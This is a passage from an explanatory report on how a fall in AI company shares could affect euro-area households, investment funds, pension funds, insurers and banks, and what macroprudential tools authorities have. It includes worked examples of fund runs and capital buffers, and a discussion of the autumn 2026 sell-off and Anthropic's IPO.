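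The rows overlap because insurers and pension funds own a large part of the investment funds. When AI shares fall, an investment fund and a pension fund that owns part of it may both record the same loss.

Shares are a much larger exposure than debt. European households hold €440 billion of shares in the seven largest American technology companies, about eleven times the value of the hyperscalers' euro bonds. Investors outside the euro area own some of those bonds.

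Many households hold these shares through index funds. American companies make up roughly 70% of a typical index of shares in rich countries, and large technology companies were about 31% of the American market in November 2025. A saver with €10,000 in a fund tracking that index therefore owned about €2,200 of large technology companies' shares.

Most euro area households are less exposed than this saver. The ECB noted in May 2026 that they keep a relatively large part of their financial wealth in bank deposits and that listed shares play a smaller role. About a tenth of their financial wealth is in investment funds, and a larger part is in life insurance and pensions, which also invest in funds. The €440 billion is a little over 1% of their total financial wealth.

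Some people have much more to lose than the average suggests. ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026), a September report by the EU's securities markets regulator, warns that small investors, especially younger ones, have built up significant holdings of American shares. A disorderly fall in share prices would hurt them far more than it would hurt a household with its savings in the bank.

### A run on a fund

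An open-ended fund sells new shares to investors and buys them back on request, often on any working day. For each share, it pays the stated value, which is the total value of its assets divided by the number of shares. Many such funds have a liquidity mismatch, meaning they promise to repay investors sooner than they can sell their assets at a fair price.

Suppose a fund owns €10 million in cash and €90 million in corporate bonds, and its investors hold 100 million shares worth €1 each. If some investors become nervous and return 20 million shares, the fund owes them €20 million. It pays €10 million from its cash and has to sell bonds to raise the rest.

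Buyers know the fund is in a hurry, so they offer 5% less than the stated value. To raise €10 million, the fund has to sell bonds it had valued at €10.53 million. That leaves bonds worth €79.47 million for the remaining 80 million shares, or 99.3 cents a share. The investors who stayed have lost about 0.7%, while those who left have lost nothing.

The fund now has no cash. If investors return another 20 million shares and the discount is still 5%, the loss to those who remain grows to 2.4%, because the fund must raise the whole amount by selling bonds and fewer investors are left to share it. Anyone who expects more withdrawals has a reason to leave before the others, even if they think the bonds are sound. Economists call this a first-mover advantage.

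A manager who expects a second wave may prefer to keep a tenth of the fund in cash throughout. This makes the fund safer later, but the manager has to sell more bonds at the start, raising €18 million and costing the remaining investors 1.2% instead of 0.7%.

A loss of 0.7% is probably too small to start a run by itself, since many savers would never notice it. Savers have a much stronger reason to leave when the fund's stated value is out of date. If the bonds have lost 5% but the fund has not yet recorded the fall, each share is worth only 95.5 cents, but those who leave still receive €1. The remaining savers are then left with shares worth 94.4 cents each, a loss of 5.6%, whereas everyone would have lost 4.5% if the loss had been shared equally.

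Assets that seldom trade, such as private loans to data centres, often have outdated values. Nvidia shares trade throughout the day, so their values are rarely outdated and a fund can sell them quickly at close to the quoted price. A fall in AI shares could lead to large withdrawals from share funds, but a run caused by liquidity mismatch is much more likely at funds that own AI debt.

Managers can remove most of the first-mover advantage by charging departing investors for the cost of selling assets. In the example, the fund could sell bonds valued at €10 million for €9.5 million and pay the departing investors €19.5 million. The remaining 80 million shares would still be worth €1 each.

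Many funds have this option but don't use it. Madouros reports that about 85% of Irish open-ended funds have at least one tool of this kind. But only about half of high-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies, used one in 2022 and 2023, although markets were turbulent for part of that time. Only about 15% of funds specifically estimated how far their own sales would push prices down, which is the cost that grows most in a crisis.

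### When many funds sell at once

A single fund of this size would hardly affect the bond market. A 5% discount is more likely when many funds are selling similar bonds. Suppose a thousand identical funds together own €90 billion of bonds and €10 billion in cash, and investors withdraw a fifth of their money, or €20 billion. After using all their cash, the funds have to sell bonds to raise the other €10 billion. If every €2 billion of sales lowers bond prices by 1%, prices fall by about 5%.

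Each manager has acted reasonably but made the others' position worse. The lower price also reduces the value of these bonds for every other owner, including an insurer that did not want to sell.

Investors may then react to the fall by withdrawing more. If every 1% fall in prices leads to further sales that lower them by another k%, the falls add up to:

total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

A first fall of 5% becomes 7.1% if k is 0.3 and 12.5% if k is 0.6. As k approaches 1, the fall has no limit until someone with spare cash starts to buy. k depends on how nervous investors are and how many buyers see low prices as a bargain, so it can be small for years and then rise in a week.

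Investors withdrew about a tenth of the assets of the average American corporate bond fund over two months around March 2020. Madouros recalls that withdrawals from funds with hard-to-sell assets added to the selling when buyers were already scarce, and that markets worked properly again only after "extraordinary central bank interventions".

The IMF's *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025) estimates that American mutual funds would have to sell nearly $200 billion of bonds if they faced withdrawals like those of March 2020 and interest rates rose by 0.8 percentage points. About three-quarters of the bonds sold would be US government debt, which funds sell first because it is normally the easiest to sell. Roughly $1 trillion of US government bonds changes hands on an ordinary day, so the market could absorb such sales in calm conditions, though perhaps not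 in another rush for cash like that of 2020.

There are signs of strain in 2026 too, though not on that scale. The ECB warns in its Review that growing leverage and "redemption pressures", meaning investors asking for their money back, could reveal liquidity weaknesses in investment funds. Part of ESMA's September report covers property funds that have suspended withdrawals. Property funds are the extreme case of a liquidity mismatch, because they can't quickly sell part of a building to repay investors.

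### Most funds did repay their investors

The fund industry can point to a good record. ESMA examined European corporate bond and property funds after March 2020 and found that the vast majority had met all withdrawals and only a few had suspended them. A fund is also much less fragile than a bank because it owes its investors only what its assets are worth, so a fall in prices reduces what it owes without making it bankrupt.

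Central banks helped funds keep paying investors who withdrew money in March 2020, which makes the funds' record less reassuring. The ECB announced €750 billion of bond purchases on 18 March, and five days later the Federal Reserve said it would buy corporate bonds. Nobody knows how many funds would have kept paying for another month without that support.

When a fund sells bonds to meet every withdrawal, its investors get their money, but the sales strain the bond market and companies that need to borrow that week have to pay more. The number of funds that failed to pay is therefore a better measure of investor protection than of financial stability.

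The industry has stronger evidence from 2022, when interest rates rose so fast that many European bond funds lost more than a tenth of their value. No general run followed, and the ECB did not have to rescue the funds. The losses built up over months, which gave investors time to adjust and buyers time to appear. Funds would probably cope as well again if AI companies disappointed investors gradually, but they would be in more danger if lenders lost confidence in AI debt within a few days.

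### Insurers and pension funds

Rising yields reduce the value of a pension fund's bonds, but they often reduce the present value of the pensions it owes even more, as they did in Britain in 2022. Suppose a fund has to pay pensions of €100 million in 20 years. It needs €55.4 million today if the interest rate is 3%, but only €45.6 million if the rate is 4%, because its money will earn more in the meantime.

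If the fund holds the €55.4 million in bonds that repay everything after ten years, the same rise in rates lowers their value to €50.3 million. The fund loses about €5 million on its assets, but its obligations shrink by almost €10 million. This is a large part of why the ECB can report that insurers and pension funds "weather rising yields and market volatility".

The danger comes from how pension funds protect themselves against falling interest rates, which would increase the value of their obligations faster than that of their bonds. Many funds use interest rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays the changing short-term rate. A fund that receives the fixed rate gains when long-term rates fall and loses when they rise.

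Suppose the fund has a 20-year swap on €30 million and receives a fixed 3%. If long-term rates reach 4%, it receives €300,000 a year less than it would under a new contract. Over 20 years, that shortfall is worth about €4.1 million today, and the other side can demand cash to cover it, known as a margin call. On paper the fund is about as well off as before, because the value of its pension obligations has fallen by about as much as its bonds and swap have lost. But the cash may be due the next day, 20 years before the saving on pensions arrives. If the fund has too little cash, it has to sell bonds or withdraw money from other funds, whose managers may then have to sell assets.

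A fall in AI shares can cause the same problem through currency contracts. European institutions that own American shares often agree in advance to sell dollars for euros at a fixed rate, which protects them if the dollar weakens. Suppose a pension fund does this for all $100 million of its American shares when one euro buys one dollar. If the shares then lose 20% and the dollar gains 5%, the shares are worth €84 million and the fund owes €5 million in cash on its currency contract.

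This depends on the dollar, which has usually risen in a crisis because investors wanted safety. It fell with American shares during the tariff turmoil of April 2025, and the ECB used a special feature in that November's Review to examine whether the dollar's role as a safe haven had changed. If the dollar fell again with AI shares, institutions with currency contracts would receive cash just when they needed it.

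Life insurers face a different risk because many of their customers hold policies that guarantee a return and can be cancelled early. If a policy pays 2% and a new government bond pays 4%, some customers will cancel, and the insurer may have to sell old bonds at a loss to repay them. In February 2023 Italy's insurance supervisor stopped customers of the life insurer Eurovita from cashing in their policies after rising rates had weakened the company. Cases like this are rare. Customers often lose a tax advantage or pay a charge when they cancel, and insurers with enough cash coming in from new premiums don't have to sell anything.

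Pension funds can also reduce a fall in share prices. A fund that aims to keep 40% of its money in shares might hold €40 million in shares and €60 million in bonds. If shares fall by 25%, they make up only a third of the remaining €90 million, and the fund has to buy €6 million of shares to get back to 40%. It would be buying when open-ended funds were selling. But it needs spare cash or bonds that it can sell at a fair price, and margin calls or a fall in bond prices could leave it without either.

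### Index funds and Anthropic's flotation

On 19 November 2026, the day after the ECB published its Review, the AI developer Anthropic began trading on the American stock exchange Nasdaq. It had sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering in history, according to *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO* (Rogers, 2026). It priced the shares at $83 each, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. The rocket company SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

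*Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50. That was 34% above the offer price, so investors who had bought in the offering were ahead by almost $28 billion. The rise was larger than the long-run American first-day average of about 19%, but only about half the average for 1999, near the height of the dotcom boom. Index funds contributed little to the rise, because a company cannot join the main indices on the morning it starts trading. The buyers had chosen these shares specifically, two weeks after a steep fall in technology stocks.

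Index funds buy later. When an index admits a company, every fund that copies the index has to buy the company's shares. *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026), the third special feature of the ECB's Review, examines large IPOs together with passive investing, which means investing through index funds.

MSCI can add a very large newly listed company to its widely used international indices after ten trading days, whereas the S&P 500 has traditionally required a year of trading and a record of profits. Revell expects Anthropic's shares to reach index funds and American retirement plans over time.

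The amount that funds must buy depends on the free float, the shares that outsiders can trade. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its debut, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). The shares it had sold were worth about $109 billion at the opening price, or at most about 7% of the company. Founders, employees and early backers own most of the rest, and these insiders usually agree not to sell for some months after a company goes public.

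Suppose the companies in an index have €10 trillion of tradable shares, and index funds own a fifth of them, or €2 trillion. A company with €100 billion of tradable shares then joins, with a weight in the index of just under 1%. The funds have to buy almost €20 billion of its shares, a fifth of those available, at whatever price the market sets. They pay by selling the same amount of other companies' shares. If insiders later sell and its tradable shares grow to €500 billion, the company's weight rises to 4.8% and the funds have to buy another €75 billion.

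In this way, the savings of people who never heard of the flotation help insiders sell at a good price. If that price was too high, those savers bear much of the later loss.

The effect on prices may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because other investors know the rules and buy beforehand. The economists Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that shares gained more than 7% on joining the S&P 500 in the 1990s but less than 1% in the 2010s. Most of those companies had plenty of tradable shares, so the finding is harder to apply to a giant company with only 7% of its shares available to outsiders. SpaceX and Anthropic are almost the only examples of that size.

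Index funds do little to speed up a fall once it begins. If a company's share price halves, its weight in the index roughly halves too, and the fund does not need to sell any of its shares. Many index funds are also exchange-traded, so investors can sell their fund shares to other investors without taking cash out of the fund. But when investors withdraw more than they put in, the fund sells a little of every company it owns, so trouble at a few AI companies lowers the share prices of unrelated businesses. The ECB studied this tendency of shares to move together in its November 2024 Review.

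### Ireland's €5.6 trillion of funds

Ireland is the legal home of most of Europe's exchange-traded funds, and so of much of the money European savers have in American shares. Only two countries are home to more fund assets. Over ten years, the assets of Ireland's investment funds grew from about €1.6 trillion to €5.6 trillion, and the number of funds rose from around 6,000 to more than 9,000, according to a June speech published by the Central Bank of Ireland (2026).

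A fund's legal home is a poor guide to who would lose money. A French saver may own an Irish fund that a company in London manages and that invests in California. If AI shares fall, people outside Ireland will bear most of the loss on Irish funds. But the Irish authorities supervise these funds, so they are responsible for weaknesses that mainly affect other countries.

The gilt crisis of 2022 was an example. Madouros says the Irish funds through which British pension schemes held gilts had about €350 billion of assets just before it. Ireland's hedge funds have slightly more, about €400 billion, and some use far more leverage. But he considers them unlikely to endanger the system on their own, because they hold less than 0.2% of government debt in core markets and at most about 2% of any type of asset. He adds that their variety makes the system more resilient, since they invest around the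 world and have many kinds of investors. Nearly all the pension schemes' funds owned gilts and had the same type of client, so they had to sell the same bonds in the same week. A group of funds that all hold AI debt would resemble the pension schemes' funds more than the hedge funds.

The Central Bank of Ireland published its own financial stability review on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In May its main concerns had been energy supplies, cyber risks and a market correction that non-banks might amplify, according to its *Global risks to Irish financial system have intensified* (2026). The Dublin Channel's *Central Bank warns global risks to Irish financial system are rising* reports that by November it was highlighting debt-financed AI investment and rising sovereign risk, along with geopolitical tensions and cyberattacks. It warned that one shock could set off others, and found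 that global growth increasingly depends on AI investment and that leveraged investors could add to stress in government bond markets.

The governor, Gabriel Makhlouf, nonetheless called the country's financial system resilient and left policies for non-banks unchanged. He presumably judged that the risks had grown but did not yet require stricter rules for Irish funds.

Ireland would probably lose more from an AI crash through its budget and labour market than through its funds. It relies heavily on large technology companies for jobs and tax revenue (The Irish Times, *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats*, 2026). Ten companies paid more than half of the country's corporation tax in 2024.

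## How badly could a fall in AI stocks hurt the euro area?

A moderate fall in AI shares would probably reduce euro area growth by a few tenths of a percentage point. A collapse like the one after 2000 could eliminate most of a year's growth, though the area's banks would probably survive. These are rough judgements, because the published scenarios mostly concern the United States or the whole world. Andersson and colleagues at the ECB wrote in August that a sharp correction would have "severe consequences for the euro area", but they concentrated on who owns the shares and how losses might spread, and did not assume a particular fall in prices or estimate the lost output.

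### How losses would reach the economy

Households would lose money quickly but might not cut their spending much. They held about €440 billion of American technology shares in the third quarter of 2025. If those shares lost half their value and households spent three cents less a year for each euro lost, their yearly spending would fall by €6.6 billion, or about 0.04% of the euro area's national income of roughly €16 trillion. Even if they reacted twice as strongly, the effect would be hard to detect in the statistics.

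A general fall in markets would matter more. Households have roughly €4 trillion in investment funds of all kinds. If those funds lost a quarter of their value, the same reaction would reduce spending by €30 billion, or 0.2% of national income. Andersson and colleagues consider it likely that a fall would spread to Europe, because euro area and American shares have historically moved closely together. But they found European shares much cheaper than American ones relative to profits, and "old economy" companies with little connection to AI dominate the European market.

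Americans own far more shares than Europeans do, so they would probably cut their spending more, including on European goods. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, around 3% of its national income. If those exports fell by 4%, the direct loss would be about 0.12% of income.

Some exporters depend on AI much more directly. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sold more than €30 billion worth of goods and services in 2025, largely to chip makers in Asia, which would order fewer machines if demand for AI chips collapsed. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so their spending decisions affect suppliers in other countries.

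The effect on investment by European companies is the hardest to estimate and could be the largest. Lower share prices and nervous lenders make it more expensive to raise money, and managers who expect weaker sales postpone projects even when they can get financing. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) described how investment could fall even if AI makes businesses more productive, because competition might leave AI companies with lower profits than investors expect.

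Business investment is roughly an eighth of the euro area's national income, so a 5% cut would lower demand by about 0.6% of income. Foreign suppliers would bear part of that drop, since European companies import much of their computer equipment. The cut may also be smaller than 5%. Andersson and colleagues found a steady digital expansion in the euro area, with rising productivity and little sign of exuberance among digital service companies, so there may be fewer reckless projects to cancel.

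Together, these examples add up to a loss of about 0.9% of national income. The IMF expects the euro area to grow by 1.1% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), so a loss of that size would wipe out most of a year's growth. The total depends heavily on the guess about investment. If companies cut investment by 1% instead of 5%, the loss is less than half as large.

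Lower interest rates would normally absorb part of the shock. The ECB cut its main rate from 4.75% to 2% between 2001 and 2003. Andersson and colleagues argue that central banks and governments have markedly less room to respond today. That is surely true of heavily indebted governments, but the argument is weaker for central banks. They have been raising rates this year, so they have room to cut, and a collapse in AI investment would reduce inflation. The ECB would be in a much harder position if expensive energy kept inflation high while investment collapsed.

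### What the published scenarios assume

The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (January 2026) cites an earlier scenario in which AI shares fall moderately, borrowing becomes harder, and world growth is 0.4 percentage points lower than in the main forecast. For comparison, the IMF estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil, has reduced world growth by about 0.3 points this year, according to Xinhua.

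If the euro area lost as much as the world average, its growth would fall by 0.4 percentage points, from 1.1% to 0.7%. It might lose less, because the IMF expected the additional damage from a larger fall to be concentrated in tech-heavy regions such as the United States and Asia. The IMF also estimated that AI could add 0.3 points to world growth in 2026 if it started to deliver the promised productivity gains.

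Gita Gopinath, until recently the IMF's second-highest official, considered a much bigger fall in an October 2025 article for *The Economist*. She calculated that a crash on the scale of the dotcom one would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. American consumption growth would fall by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, before counting any cut in investment. Her figures imply that Americans would spend three to four cents less for each dollar they lost, close to the rate in the example for Europe.

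| Analysis | Assumed fall in shares | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, scenario from October 2025 | Moderate, for AI shares | The world economy, with tighter borrowing conditions | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | As large as the dotcom crash | Spending by American households | American growth about 2 points lower |
| Andersson and colleagues, August 2026 | Not specified | Ownership of shares and links between markets | No estimate of lost output |

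The two results are closer than they look. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, so a loss of 2 points of growth there would by itself take about half a point off world growth. But Gopinath needed a far larger fall in share prices to get that loss, because she counted only household spending. The IMF's scenario also includes tighter borrowing conditions, which can do a lot of damage even when share prices fall moderately.

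Both analyses date from 2025. Technology companies have borrowed much more since then, so the same fall in share prices could now hurt more lenders. However, Kurtenbach reports that the IMF's latest forecast already assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. AI investment would have to slow more sharply than that to reduce growth below 1.1%.

The dotcom crash offers a rough comparison. Shares in the euro area's largest companies lost roughly two-thirds of their value between March 2000 and March 2003. The region's economy grew by almost 4% in 2000, about 2% in 2001 and about 1% in 2002. The committee of economists that dates euro area recessions classed this as a long pause in growth rather than a recession. Expensive oil and the attacks of 11 September 2001 also contributed to the slowdown, and European phone companies had borrowed enormous sums to buy mobile licences and build networks.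 American companies owe most of today's AI debt, which is a good reason to expect less damage in Europe this time.

The euro area may face a greater danger than a fall in AI shares. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a separate set of forecasts for stress in commodity and bond markets. Stress in both could hurt Europe more, because it imports most of its oil and gas and has several heavily indebted governments. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a senior IMF official whom Kurtenbach quotes, also called a correction in AI shares only one of several risks, alongside rising bond yields and cyberattacks.

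### How much have banks lent to AI companies?

Euro area banks have lent little to AI companies directly. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), which its banking supervisors prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November, estimates the amount at about €62 billion in the second quarter, or 1.2% of everything banks had lent or promised to companies.

Euro area banks had committed a much smaller sum, €24.3 billion, to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries by June, according to ECB figures reported in EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The supervisors' €62 billion estimate is larger because they counted whole industries, such as chips, data centres and software development, so it includes loans to ordinary software companies that may have little to do with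 AI.

The larger figure excludes loans made through special-purpose companies, as well as data centres that official statistics classify as property. The smaller one excludes some loans that banks recorded outside the euro area. Banks had promised but not yet lent about €11 billion of the €24.3 billion. A company in trouble is likely to borrow the money it was promised while it still can, so the banks' loans to these companies could rise from about €13 billion to €24 billion just as the companies became riskier.

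### Could the banks absorb the losses?

Supervisors measure a bank's capital against its risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The main measure, the Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio, counts only the best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. The ECB requires an average ratio of 11.2% in 2026, European Newsroom reports. The large banks it supervises directly had a ratio of about 16% in 2025.

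A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 16% ratio has €16 billion of capital. It could lose €4.8 billion and still meet an 11.2% requirement. For all the large banks together, this headroom is roughly €400 billion. Losing the entire €62 billion, which is close to impossible, would use up less than a sixth of it, and the banks could set their yearly profits against the loss first.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes many of the rules for banks, tested a far worse case in 2025. In its scenario the EU economy shrank by about 6% over three years, and 64 large banks lost €547 billion. Their average CET1 ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points, to about 12%. This is strong evidence that the banking system could survive a serious recession. But some banks may be much weaker than the average, and the exercise tested only whether banks had enough capital, so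 it doesn't show whether they might run short of cash.

Supervisors use the liquidity coverage ratio to judge whether a bank could run short of cash. It compares the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds with the money it would expect to pay out during 30 days of stress. The minimum is 100%, and the large euro area banks were above 150% in 2025. That is a comfortable margin unless the stress is much worse than the rules assume.

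Safe banks may still lend less after a crash. In the written overview, the ECB reports that weak demand for loans and banks' view of risk have mainly shaped lending to companies in recent years, and that there is no sign a shortage of capital has held lending back. A crash would probably lead banks to see more risk and companies to want fewer loans.

Banks that try to protect their capital ratios can make this much worse. To keep a ratio of 16% after losing €1 of capital, a bank has to cut its risk-weighted assets by €6.25. If it lets the ratio fall, it doesn't have to cut any. The damage to the economy therefore depends partly on whether banks are willing to use their headroom.

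### The links between banks and non-banks

Losses on AI are more likely to reach banks through other financial firms. The ECB's supervisors describe euro area banks' exposure to private credit as relatively small and concentrated in the largest banks. But a bank that lends to a private-credit fund may not know how many of the fund's loans depend on data centres. If several of those loans fail, the fund's investors lose money before the bank does, so the bank's loss is likely to be late and small unless the fund has borrowed heavily.

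Non-banks also lend to banks. Investment funds keep spare cash in bank accounts and buy banks' short-term debt. If many funds faced withdrawals at once, they could take money out of banks in the same week. The ECB warned in its November 2025 Review that growing links with non-banks could expose weaknesses in banks' funding when markets are under stress. Ordinary savers' deposits are steadier, partly because EU countries guarantee them up to €100,000 per person at each bank.

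Banks also rely on non-banks for protection against bad loans, which is the subject of Box 6 in the ECB's latest Review. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans but pays an investor to bear part of the losses. Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans to companies, and a fund agrees to cover the first €80 million of losses in return for a yearly fee. If the loans lose €50 million, the fund covers it all. Because the bank carries less risk, its supervisor lets it hold less capital against those loans.

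Such a fund often hands over the €80 million at the start, so the bank is safe even if the fund later fails. But if funds have lost money on AI and no longer want to sell protection when the contract ends, the bank needs more capital for the same loans at a time when capital is expensive. If the fund borrowed its €80 million from another bank, some of the risk stays in the banking system.

The ECB's supervisors conclude that "European banks would not be immune" if trouble spread. They also mention strains unrelated to AI. More companies are going bankrupt, and the recent fall in government bond prices is already raising banks' borrowing costs. The EBA's *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026) similarly finds banks strong in capital, liquidity and profits but sensitive to government debt and increasingly tied to other financial firms. A fall in AI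 shares would be most dangerous to banks if it coincided with a recession and a further fall in government bond prices.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On 5 November, three days after Vujčić's Dublin speech, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, close to its level a month earlier, according to Xinhua.

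There is no evidence that the speech caused the fall. Vujčić had given a similar warning in September, and chip shares had begun falling before he spoke in Dublin. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections on 3 November would slow the construction of data centres. In her letter of 6 November, Lagarde pointed to disappointing results and spending announcements from large American technology companies, which had shown how sensitive markets were to doubts about AI investment.

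European savers lost money, but not enough to have much effect on the economy. If their €440 billion of technology shares fell by 12%, as the Nasdaq did, they lost about €53 billion. If they cut their annual spending by three cents for each euro lost, they would spend about €1.6 billion less a year, or 0.01% of the euro area's income.

The evidence on whether stress spread further is mixed and covers different periods. In the foreword to its Review, the ECB refers only to "recent volatility". Some of its charts end on 10 November, so the Review covers the first days of the sell-off better than early December.

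Credit markets showed some strain, but the hyperscalers' borrowing costs had already begun to rise by August, so the fall in shares cannot fully explain it.

Government bonds were under pressure mainly for reasons other than losses on technology shares. French bonds had their worst days a month before the Nasdaq fell, and by mid-November they had recovered somewhat against German bonds. If losses on technology shares had been forcing investors to sell the bonds of weaker governments, French bonds would probably have weakened when the Nasdaq fell.

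The ECB publishes its statistics on investment funds weeks after the month they cover, so it is too early to judge withdrawals from them. Four days after the fall, the ECB's supervisors called the banking sector financially sound and blamed banks' rising borrowing costs on government debt. EconoTimes reports that the ECB's Review also found that banks had not suffered widespread losses.

Anthropic's record share sale succeeded only two weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day, which was the clearest sign that the market was orderly. Investors had become more selective about price, but they were still willing to put enormous sums into AI.

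### Why a larger fall could be different

In the autumn, euro area banks withstood a 12% fall in the Nasdaq and a much steeper one in chip shares, but the damage from a larger fall can't be estimated by scaling up that result. Suppose a bank has lent €75 against shares worth €100. If the shares fall by 12% or 24%, they still cover the loan and the bank loses nothing. If they fall by 48% before the bank can sell them, it loses €23. A small fall can therefore harm no lenders and still reveal very little about which ones would lose money in a large fall.

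The fall may have made the financial system slightly safer. Shares that have lost a quarter of their value have less far to drop, and some investors who had borrowed too much have probably sold. But investors who kept their shares now have less money to absorb another loss, so a second fall of the same size could force more of them to sell.

A more serious limit is that the sell-off did not show what happens when AI profits disappoint. Companies whose revenue keeps growing can pay their rent and interest whatever happens to their share price. If customers spent less on AI than expected, shareholders would lose money and some borrowers would also miss payments, causing losses for the private lenders, insurers and banks that were mostly unaffected in the autumn.

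Profits could grow quickly and still disappoint investors. According to Lagarde, analysts expect profits per share at the S&P 500's technology companies to grow by around 45% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, profits would triple in three years. If they only doubled, which would be very good by ordinary standards, they would still be about a third below the forecast.

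## What can the authorities do about it?

Euro-area authorities can try to ensure that banks and funds are able to bear losses on American technology shares without dumping assets or cutting off borrowers. They cannot stop the shares from falling if investors decide the companies are worth less.

### Who can do what

National authorities hold most powers. In each country, the central bank or a similar body decides how much extra capital banks must hold against system-wide trouble, and usually how much households may borrow to buy a home. A national supervisor oversees the funds based there. The ECB supervises the largest banks directly and can raise a national capital buffer it considers too low, but it cannot lower one and has no such power over funds.

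The European Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings and recommendations. An authority that receives a recommendation must follow it or explain why it won't. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, mainly coordinates national supervisors. New powers require a law passed by the European Parliament and the member governments, which usually takes years.

The ECB therefore has to rely heavily on persuasion. Its *Governing Council statement on macroprudential policies* (8 July 2026) asked national authorities to keep their capital buffers and mortgage limits in place. The ECB can overrule a country that sets its buffers too low, but not one that relaxes its mortgage limits.

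| Tool | Who decides | In force? | Which risk it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital buffers | National authorities; the ECB can raise them | Yes | Losses at non-banks, if they spread to banks |
| Limits on household borrowing | National authorities | In most countries | None directly |
| Fund liquidity tools | Mostly fund managers | Yes, but authorities can rarely impose them in advance | Losses at non-banks, bond-market stress |
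| Leverage limits on funds | National authorities, after ESMA's advice | For a few types of fund | Losses at non-banks, bond-market stress |
| Minimum haircuts on loans against bonds | EU legislators would have to create the power | No | Bond-market stress |
| Shared data on non-banks | EU legislators and national authorities | Partly | All three, by showing who is exposed |

### Bank capital buffers

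A capital buffer is capital that a bank must hold on top of its minimum requirement. Authorities can lower some of these buffers, called releasable buffers, as soon as losses spread.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, €12 billion of capital and a requirement of 11%, of which 2 percentage points are releasable. It loses €2 billion, so its ratio drops to 10%. To get back to 11%, it would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by about €9 billion, mostly by lending less. If the authority releases the buffer, the requirement falls to 9% and the bank doesn't have to cut anything. (Banks may legally dip into a buffer without a release, but the rules then restrict their dividends and bonuses, so managers often prefer to reduce lending.)

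Buffers are especially useful when high inflation keeps central banks from cutting interest rates in a slump. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* argues that releasing buffers can then support lending, provided that authorities built them up beforehand.

Every country in the EU's banking union now has a releasable buffer of some kind, and a few are adding to theirs. EconoTimes reports that Lithuania will raise its buffer from 1% to 1.25% in August 2027 and Croatia from 2% to 2.25% that October, while Cyprus will activate a new 1% buffer at the end of 2026. Banks normally get about a year's notice of an increase, so a country that waits for AI shares to fall before raising its buffer will be too late.

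The evidence that releasing capital buffers works is encouraging but inconclusive. Several countries released buffers in March 2020 and their banks kept lending, but governments were guaranteeing many of the loans, so nobody can say how much the releases helped.

### Limits on borrowers

Borrower-based measures cap a loan relative to the borrower's income or the value of the home. In Ireland, for example, most first-time buyers can borrow up to four times their yearly income. These caps reduce the number of families who would default if they lost their jobs in a technology slump, but they have no effect on AI valuations, bond markets or funds.

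John Fell, an ECB economist, combined estimates from many earlier studies in a special feature of the May Review. He found that macroprudential measures slow household borrowing more clearly than they slow house prices, and that tightening has more visible effects than loosening. If the difference between tightening and loosening also holds for banks, authorities should expect building buffers to have more effect than releasing them.

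After the crash of 1929, the United States introduced a similar limit for shares by giving the Federal Reserve the power to set the minimum part of a purchase that investors had to pay with their own money. The Fed changed this minimum margin often between 1947 and 1974. Evidence that it curbed borrowing or calmed the stock market is "at best mixed", according to Vítor Constancio (2016), then the ECB's Vice-President, who also pointed to the rule's limited scope. An investor who can't borrow from a broker can often get the same exposure through derivatives.

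### Rules for funds that promise quick repayment

Under EU rules that were due to apply from April 2026, managers of most open-ended funds must choose at least two tools for handling heavy withdrawals, such as notice periods or charges on departing investors. But managers generally decide when to use them, and many Irish managers did not use similar tools in 2022 and 2023.

The best argument for letting an authority act on many funds at once is that a manager who imposes a charge alone may lose customers to a rival who doesn't. The ECB wants a power to do so before a crisis, for instance by requiring investors to give longer notice before withdrawing from any of a whole group of funds that own hard-to-sell assets. With three months' notice, a fund could sell bonds gradually instead of accepting whatever price buyers offer that day. But savers would lose quick access to their money, and the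 most nervous may give notice at the first hint of trouble.

Money market funds, which hold very short-term debt and which companies use almost like bank accounts, are a separate problem. In his Frankfurt speech of 16 November, Vujčić called for these funds to hold larger liquidity buffers that are "more usable in times of stress", Morningstar reported. A buffer can be hard to use if investors expect a fund to restrict withdrawals once its cash drops below a set level, because they then try to withdraw their money before that happens. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules among the large economies, made proposals on this in 2021, but five years later the EU still hadn't fully put them into law.

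### Ireland's limit on property funds

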